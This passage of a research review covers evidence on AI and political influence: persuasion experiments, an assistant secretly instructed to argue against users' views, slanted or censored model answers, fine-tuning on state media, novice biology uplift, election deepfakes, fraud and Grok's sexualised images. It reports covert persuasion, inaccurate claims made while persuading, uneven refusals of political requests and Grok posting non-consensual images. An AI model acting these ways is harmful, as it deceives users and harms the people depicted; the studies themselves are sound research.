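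The AI Now Institute would be less satisfied with that result. It objects to how companies and governments use AI, such as to watch workers more closely or make decisions that people cannot appeal, and ten competing suppliers could sell tools for this as easily as three. It wants society to reject the present course of large-scale AI. It also calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", because the companies depend on expensive technology and patient investors. Those weaknesses are real, but the companies that own the data centres have other profitable businesses and would probably survive a slump.

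Marciniak's position is between these two. In this view, large companies can provide reliable services that benefit many people. Competition law is necessary but insufficient, because someone who loses a job or a public benefit through an AI system also needs an explanation, access to the evidence and a person who can reverse the decision. Marciniak would therefore have public bodies refuse to buy AI systems they cannot inspect or replace. This position comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense. It is also the hardest of the three to test with the available figures, which cover chips, scores and revenue but not how many customers could leave or how many appeals succeed.

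## Experiments on persuasion, built-in views and help for novices

Experiments can show whether a company's AI changes what people think or do, because researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and then compare the groups. Sales figures can show how many people use the AI, but not how it affects them.

Both sides of the dispute have reason to care about persuasive AI. A propagandist can run a chatbot and try to draw people into conversation, which would be public misuse. A controller can bias an assistant that millions of people already use, and doing this without telling them is stealth persuasion. The propagandist has to find an audience but can choose the topic, while the controller usually has to wait for users to raise it.

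### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The model had instructions to persuade them to take one side on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

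Some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking to one. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41 per cent) more than reading did, and talking to the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52 per cent) more. These figures imply that reading shifted opinions by about 7 points and talking by about 10. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or about 4 points, which is still a lot for one short conversation.

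Larger models were more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding an estimated 1.59 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after their initial training. This matters because the richest companies would have persuasive AI largely to themselves if persuasiveness depended mainly on a model's size.

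The researchers also made a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. At each turn it drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o.

A model this small can run on a laptop, so the result seems to support concerns about public misuse. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations, and a lone propagandist would need a similar collection. A company with a popular chatbot has far more conversations to learn from, though it would still have to find out whose minds had changed.

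Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. But many of the claims were wrong. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Ordering a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

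### Changing minds and collecting signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to act, which takes more effort than giving an opinion in a survey. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The control group talked to a model about a non-political subject, such as recycling.

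The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, but also different persuasion strategies and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that the newer models were more persuasive.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The results for factual arguments are stronger evidence that the two effects differ. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue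 was one of the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign.

This may be because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A chatbot can therefore get sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind, which would be as useful to a charity as to an extremist group with many passive supporters.

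Participants in both sets of experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics, so the results show what such a conversation can do, but not how often people would choose to have one.

### Eight weeks with a secretly biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose what to talk about. They wanted to know what a company could achieve by giving its assistant a subtler bias than the chatbot Grok showed in May 2025, when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

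They built an assistant with web search, voice control and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
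- Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- The other 632 also used the assistant without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. The assistant had a hidden instruction to raise the subject at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where it came up naturally. People who had no opinion beforehand heard a randomly chosen side.

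At the end, the researchers measured attitudes with three questions. They expressed the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
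| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The last row makes this comparison somewhat unfair, because the open conversation had no time to wear off. If its effect faded as much as GPT-4o's did in the British experiment, about 40 per cent of it would remain after a month:

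0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations.

That would still be four times the effect of the hidden instruction.

### Why the hidden instruction did so little

Basic income rarely came up in the stealth group's conversations, so the assistant had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which nearly doubled that share. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, and it appeared in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

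Rarity explains only part of the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the approximate effect on those who heard it because of the instruction:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

The paper's own figure is 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments during the experiment, but their views changed no more than other people's. The arguments may have been too slight to have much effect. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

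In a separate test, both models substantially changed people's views of basic income in a single conversation.

Compared with people whose assistant had no hidden instruction, the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it significantly less during the experiment. A company that hid such an instruction in its assistant might lose some customers, but probably not quickly.

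### What a controller could gain by steering users secretly

These results suggest that adding a discreet instruction to a popular assistant is a weak way for a controller to change political opinions. An assistant that argued harder or raised politics more often might work better, but users and outside auditors would be more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion has to appear in what the assistant writes, so auditors could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

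The openings may be even rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on how to vote.

But a small effect on each user can add up when a product has many users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a country's voters use the same assistant, and a hidden instruction moves 1 per cent of those users from one candidate to the other. The favoured candidate gains half a percentage point of the national vote and the rival loses half a point, so the gap between them changes by one point, which could decide a close election.

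This example probably overstates the controller's influence. The experiment exposed people to arguments against their existing views, whereas a company promoting one candidate would spend much of its effort on people who already supported that candidate. It might still get more of those supporters to vote, if persuasion affects voting the way it affects signing petitions. The researchers also expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people have firmer opinions than they do about basic income.

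The uncertainty is large compared with the effect. For the question about $1,500 a month, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or several times the estimate. The result on the three-question scale was only just statistically significant.

The experiment also tested only one restrained method on one issue. A company could train persuasion into the model instead of adding an instruction, or favour certain sources when the assistant searches the web, and it could continue for years. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more careful than ordinary customers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company cannot easily change millions of minds with one hidden sentence, but weaker evidence about what a determined company could do.

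### Whose views the models express

A model can also favour one side when a user asks about politics, through how it describes people or by refusing to answer. Unlike the assistant in the experiment, it doesn't have to wait for an opening, because the user has already raised the subject.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from several countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without saying they were interested in its opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how positively the writer seemed to regard the person. This method resembles ordinary use more than a political questionnaire does, but each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences between models may come from the ratings rather than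 the descriptions.

The answers varied with both the language and the developer's region. American models answering in English gave more favorable ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese mostly gave more favorable ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes more highly, while xAI's Grok did so for those associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

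The title suggests that makers put their views into their models, but the study did not try to find the causes. Region affects a model in several ways at once. The later journal version, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, gives the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. It may reflect Russian texts more strongly just because they make up more of its training data.

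China provides better evidence of deliberate restriction because its government has published its rules. Since August 2023, the rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Regulators check how models answer sensitive questions.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

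Pan and Xu checked other explanations. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, switching to English should have removed most of the difference, but language mattered much less than where the model came from. If the Chinese models were just worse or more cautious, they should also have refused harmless questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the rules took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. Together with the written rules, though, the study makes deliberate restriction the most likely explanation.

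### Influence without the maker's intent

A government can also influence models made by companies it doesn't control. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces one way this happens. State media publish a great deal of material online, and it ends up in the models' training data.

To test whether such material matters, the researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. According to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the altered model then gave the answer more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 per cent of the time. The researchers could not retrain closed models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2 per cent of the time for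 Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o.

Those models are now old, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has repeated the main tests on current ones. Every model still gave more favourable answers in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

This could have happened without Anthropic or OpenAI intending it. Competition may not correct it, because models trained on the same websites can pick up the same slant. Buyl and colleagues recommend preventing monopolies so that people can choose among models with different views. This works better against one company's preferences than against a bias that all the companies share.

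American models may also adopt foreign restrictions on speech. Osmonbekov describes a test by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, in which researchers in Australia asked ten models to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

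The variation shows that these refusals are avoidable. It doesn't show that a foreign government asked for them, or that anyone at Anthropic wanted to protect Xi. A company trying to avoid legal trouble could produce the same pattern by accident. Proving intent would require evidence from inside the company, such as its written instructions or records of training. The comparisons also measured only the models' answers, not how much a slanted answer changes what a user believes.

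### Novices in a laboratory

The argument that public misuse is the main threat depends heavily on whether AI helps unskilled people do dangerous things. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people with little or no experience of lab work.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three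 central tasks.

Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The organisers had expected many more successes. So had the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed, who predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

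Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and the AI group generally got further through the steps of each task. The researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

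The participants' accounts help explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

The laboratory work was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The laboratory was fully equipped, and participants, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

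### Why the trial says little about current models

Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in August. By December 2026 these models were several generations old. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back, and people have had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is a useful baseline, but it can't show that today's models are safe to release without safeguards.

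Novices gained much more from AI on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The reported improvement of 4.16 times refers to the odds of a correct answer, while accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On one long written virology test, AI made no significant difference.

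The gap between the two studies supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that practical skill is a separate obstacle from knowledge, but it doesn't show how long that obstacle will last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites work in which current frontier models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. That doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

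Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. This was reasonable because the possible harm was very large, but the decision is not evidence that the models would have provided such help.

A more recent, smaller test has the same problem as the laboratory trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices used either the company's new model or Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Kimi K3 was already available, so the comparison directly assesses marginal risk. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the experiment included so few people that it could have missed a substantial difference, and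 one of them had a very unusual result. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they are at an early stage.

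## Recorded misuse in elections, fraud and sexual imagery

Experiments show how AI can affect volunteers in a study. Researchers who want to know how people have actually used AI depend on records that journalists, companies, fact-checkers and charities keep for their own purposes, and each kind of record leaves something out.

Incident databases collect cases mainly from news reports, so they miss fakes that no reporter noticed and can include ones that fooled only a few people. For the 2024 elections, the magazine WIRED listed 78 uses of AI worldwide, and the German Marshall Fund, which had started collecting in September 2023, listed 133. Many fakes probably appear on both lists. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked WIRED's list for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* and found that one of the videos used a hired actor and no AI.

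Fact-checkers' archives contain the claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, usually because those claims had already spread. The archives are useful for comparing AI with older methods of faking, but they miss most of what people send one another privately.

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. Unlike outsiders, a company can see what users asked for, but only on its own models, and it chooses what to publish. If a propagandist runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no record of it to report. If he uses two companies' models, both may report the same operation.

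Advertising trackers count paid ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that monitors American political advertising, looks for AI ads by following the news, searching for AI labels and having staff watch for AI visuals. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes its totals as an undercount because no federal law requires a label. Michael Franz, one of the directors, said in the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the group catches obvious deepfakes but misses less obvious uses of AI.

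### Covert campaigns

Threat reports are the main source on influence operations, in which people hide who they are to sway public opinion at home or abroad. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five such operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

In April 2025, Anthropic described an influence operation in which a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

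Fake accounts like these are one way to get a false story to an audience. Both cases are old, though, and far better models are now available. Companies also find it easier to disclose an operation they caught early than one that worked for months. The reports are good evidence that governments and hired firms try such operations, but weaker evidence that they usually fail.

### The elections of 2024

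PolitiFact reports that before the 2024 US election, experts warned that deepfakes could mislead voters on a large scale, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had predicted no wave of deceptive deepfakes, later reviewed the 78 cases WIRED had collected to see who had been right.

"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Excluding those scams, the share with no intent to deceive was 39 out of 74, or 53 per cent. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to report the news without exposing themselves to the government. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them. Candidates and their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those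 they seemed to want better campaign material rather than to mislead anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same fake without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. In one of the best-known cases, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. An impersonator could have made the call, since it was a fixed recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million under rules that apply with or without AI.

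Older methods were also more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the American election, found "cheap fakes" (ordinary edits, or real pictures in a false context) seven times as often as AI content. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

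These comparisons are persuasive about 2024. The estimate of a few hundred dollars is less reassuring, because it is the cost of a single fake, and someone using AI to make a thousand different fakes would not have to pay that amount for each one. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the extra fakes would compete for the same attention and mostly reach partisans who already agree with the message.

*Generative AI and elections*, a 2025 review by Simon and Altay, develops this answer. For AI to do harm by producing more misinformation, it would have to help liars more than honest publishers, and the misinformation would have to reach people and influence them. Simon and Altay grant the first condition for the sake of argument but think most misinformation fails the second, because exposure to false content is low on average and concentrated in a small fringe that looks for it. Better-looking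 fakes would do little to change this, since people care more about the source than about the quality of the image, and a shaky phone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a perfect one from a stranger.

Their argument relies on trusted sources using AI responsibly. They ask why fakes from untrusted sources would confuse anyone if mainstream media and trusted influencers do not misuse AI, and they note that news organisations have mostly been careful. But voters also trust politicians, at least those of their own party, and in 2026 politicians published the fakes.

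### Who made the AI ads of 2026

In 2024, the Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated political ads. Its counts for the 2026 midterms grew quickly. The last column shows the average spending per ad.

| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | about $610,000 |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | about $490,000 |
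| Mid-October | 220 | more than $137 million | about $620,000 |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final spending figure from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024.

Most of this money paid for showing the ads, so the total is a poor measure of how much advertising AI added. A campaign with $600,000 to spend on airtime could have run a conventional ad instead. The total also includes spending on ads that weren't deceptive, because it counts any ad generated or enhanced with AI, whether it shows a made-up street scene or a made-up confession.

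Republicans paid for most of these ads. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that in October, 81 per cent came from Republican advertisers and 12 per cent from Democrats. Deck gives the final Republican share as 90 per cent. The two figures are hard to reconcile. About 42 of the 220 ads in October were not Republican, so the Republican share could reach 90 per cent only if the total grew to around 420 by election day and every new ad was Republican. More likely, the ads were classified differently in the two counts. Both show a large imbalance, which fits the finding in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that Democratic operatives were much slower to adopt AI, partly out of concern for privacy and for their own jobs.

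Only 27 per cent of the AI ads in the October count had a label disclosing the use of AI, and only 30 states required one in any form. In September, 69 per cent of the ads had no label, but they accounted for 78 per cent of the spending, so campaigns spent roughly 60 per cent more on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one. The true share without labels is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers find AI ads partly by searching for labels.

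These ads cost about $600,000 each and came from campaigns and political groups with money, not anonymous citizens. The method partly explains this result, since a tracker of paid advertising does not cover unpaid posts. Still, the year's most prominent deepfakes came from named people who held office. A campaign has access to AI but does not control it, so its deceptive ads count as public misuse. But supporters of restriction usually have unknown individuals in mind, not Senate candidates, and restricting access to AI would be an odd way to stop a candidate whom voters, courts and election officials can already hold to account.

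### The fake James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was the best-known target. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee, spent six figures on a campaign in which a deepfake of him wore a dress and sang a 15-second parody of "Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Other clips showed a fake Talarico reading aloud posts that he had actually written. In June, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted a picture of what seemed to be a female Talarico. PolitiFact reports that Google's detection tool traced most or all of the picture to Google AI.

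Ken Paxton released a realistic ad in which an AI-made version of his opponent, Talarico, delivers some of Talarico's most controversial statements, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Another Paxton ad showed Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders and adding a portrait of himself in a crown.

All of these are deepfakes, but they mislead in different ways. Hardly anyone will think that Talarico really drew himself into the Bible, so that ad is closer to a cartoon. The clips of him reading his own posts are harder to classify because they use his real words in a fabricated performance. A fact-checker who has to mark such a clip true or false will leave out either the real words or the fake performance.

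The law did little to restrain this misuse. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the ban did not cover the ads that ran in June. Oregon requires disclosure, and by July its officials were investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who had posted many AI videos while losing a Republican primary for Congress. OPB (2026) called him a test case for the two-year-old law. Meta and X label some AI content but have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

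In 2024, campaigns used AI mostly to improve their own material. The Washington Examiner found that by June 2026 they were using it almost exclusively to attack opponents. A November 2025 study had found political professionals wary of AI because they expected voters and the press to object, but that backlash seems either not to have come or not to have mattered.

### Whether the ads changed votes

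The result of a single race, such as the one in Texas, cannot show whether deepfakes changed votes, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without them. Testing this would require comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not, for instance because a campaign had chosen at random where to show them.

In the nearest experiment, which tested consumer advertising, researchers from Syracuse University and the polling company Ipsos showed 3,000 Americans ten ads made by people and ten made with AI from the same brands' briefs. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that the AI ads were on average 14 per cent weaker on short-term effectiveness and 17 per cent weaker on long-term value to the brand. Only a quarter of viewers could identify an AI ad with some confidence, so the weaker results were not mainly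 due to viewers recognising the AI ads. The AI ads did best when they were direct and worst when they told a story.

The result may not carry over from shoe ads to politics, because attack ads are usually direct and can show an opponent doing something he never did. Strategists and experts who spoke to The Express Tribune thought the political ads were effective, though strategists sell such ads for a living. FiftyPlusOne, a site about polling and elections, doubted that the ads helped the candidates who used them.

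Campaigns may not have been trying to persuade undecided voters either. Rahmanan (2026) suggests in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* that they made absurd videos so that people would watch and share them. If so, the audience would be supporters, and the ads might raise donations or turnout without changing any opinions. In the petition experiments, too, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

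### Lost trust

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School, is more worried about people's sense of what is real. He told Axios that the more artificial media people consume, the less able they will be to tell true from false, and the less they may care. Deepfakes could do this damage without changing any votes. FiftyPlusOne adds that voters who have lost trust may also disbelieve a later ad that makes the same accusation with good evidence.

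When people doubt what is real, anyone with something to hide can benefit, such as a politician who claims that AI made a genuine recording. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think the fear of AI misinformation is exaggerated, count it among the real dangers. It also complicates the dispute over which threat is greater, because fakes made by ordinary people would then help powerful people escape accountability.

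Election officials share the concern. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that, in survey data the political scientist Lia Merivaki presented in 2026, officials worried most about the accuracy of AI answers about elections and about AI content undermining trust in the process. Officials can correct a false polling date much faster than they can convince people that the count was honest.

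But nobody has separated the effect of deepfakes from other causes of declining trust. Americans were losing faith in politicians and institutions well before 2026, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame on political polarisation and journalism's loss of income. The surveys show disapproval of deepfakes more clearly than distrust, and people can disapprove of them while still trusting the news. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something he never said.

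Even if the ads changed few votes, the objection is a good reason not to consider the matter settled. To test the objection, researchers would have to survey the same people over several years and compare those who saw many fakes with those who saw few.

### What chatbots tell voters

Voters can also get bad information by asking chatbots questions. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots (Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek) with prompts a voter or a troublemaker might use. Some prompts contained conspiracy theories, some asked whether a picture was a deepfake, and others requested deceptive images, such as a dumpster full of ballots. Bode and Groome report that the chatbots showed promise in rejecting the conspiracy theories.

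The three tasks concern different dangers. A company fails an honest user when its chatbot endorses a conspiracy theory, but helps a dishonest one when the chatbot draws the dumpster. It could do well on one task and badly on another, so a single score for "election safety" would hide what voters most need to know. ChatGPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, so the results are limited evidence about the chatbots people were using by November.

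Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested AI models on simpler facts, such as when and where to vote and who is eligible. Some models refused to answer. The answers given were mostly right 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

Only 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them asked one practical question and Greene's error rate applied, then out of 1,000 adults, 80 would have asked and between four and six would have received a wrong answer. That is a small number, but the errors would fall more heavily on Spanish speakers, and if many people use the same model, they may all get the same wrong date.

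Here the risk comes from the companies' products working badly, not from misuse. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that people asked chatbots factual political questions much more often than they asked whom to vote for.

### Fraud

AI is more useful for scams than for election fakes, because a scammer needs only one victim at a time rather than an audience, and a more convincing video may bring in more money. For that reason, Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four scams in WIRED's list as a separate problem.

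AI can increase fraud even if it makes no call more convincing. Let s be the chance that a call succeeds, L the amount the victim loses and c the cost of making the call. The fraudster's average profit per call is

s × L − c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one call in a thousand succeeds and brings in $3,000. If a person makes the calls and each costs $5, the fraudster loses money:

0.001 × 3,000 − 5 = −$2.

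If an AI voice makes them for 10 cents each, the same poor success rate is profitable:

0.001 × 3,000 − 0.10 = $2.90.

AI lowers the cost of each attempt at fraud, so frauds that were not worth attempting become worth attempting on a large scale. Misinformation is different because it already cost little to produce, and people's limited attention restricted its reach. Fraud becomes less profitable if banks delay suspicious payments or people stop trusting unexpected calls, because both reduce the share of attempts that succeed.

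Losses from AI-enabled fraud are hard to measure. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI's complaint centre, but that total did not separate the frauds that used AI. Victims often could not have known whether AI was involved. Someone who hears a grandson's voice asking for bail money may never learn whether it was a clone or a person imitating him, and a phishing email looks the same whoever wrote it. Many victims are also too embarrassed to report fraud, and companies have reason to keep it quiet so as not to worry customers.

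The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes AI-enabled scams, blackmail and intimate images as well documented, but warns that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Counts of recorded cases probably understate the total harm. They could understate or overstate AI's share of it, because people may also blame AI for a scam that did not need it.

### Sexual images

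Fake intimate images are the clearest case of harm added by AI, as the marginal-risk test suggested, and the figures have grown since. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts' improved ability to spot these videos may explain some of the rise, but hardly a 260-fold increase. Video generators improved greatly in the same period.

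A charity can count only what its analysts find, while surveys also reach victims who never told anyone and so give much larger numbers. UNICEF estimated in February 2026, from research in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The two figures are compatible because the charity counted videos that its analysts confirmed, while UNICEF estimated the number of children who say this happened to them. A child might be mistaken about how somebody made a picture, or might not know that one exists.

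Labels and detection tools might protect voters from deepfakes, but they do little for victims of sexual deepfakes, because the images hurt them even when everyone knows the images are fake.

### The Grok scandal

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often did so and posted the altered picture publicly under the original, where the woman and her followers could see it.

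The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The estimates differ partly because they covered different dates and groups of people, and partly because they defined "sexualised" differently. Neither organisation could check whether everyone pictured had consented. Even the lower estimate is far larger than any recorded count of election deepfakes.

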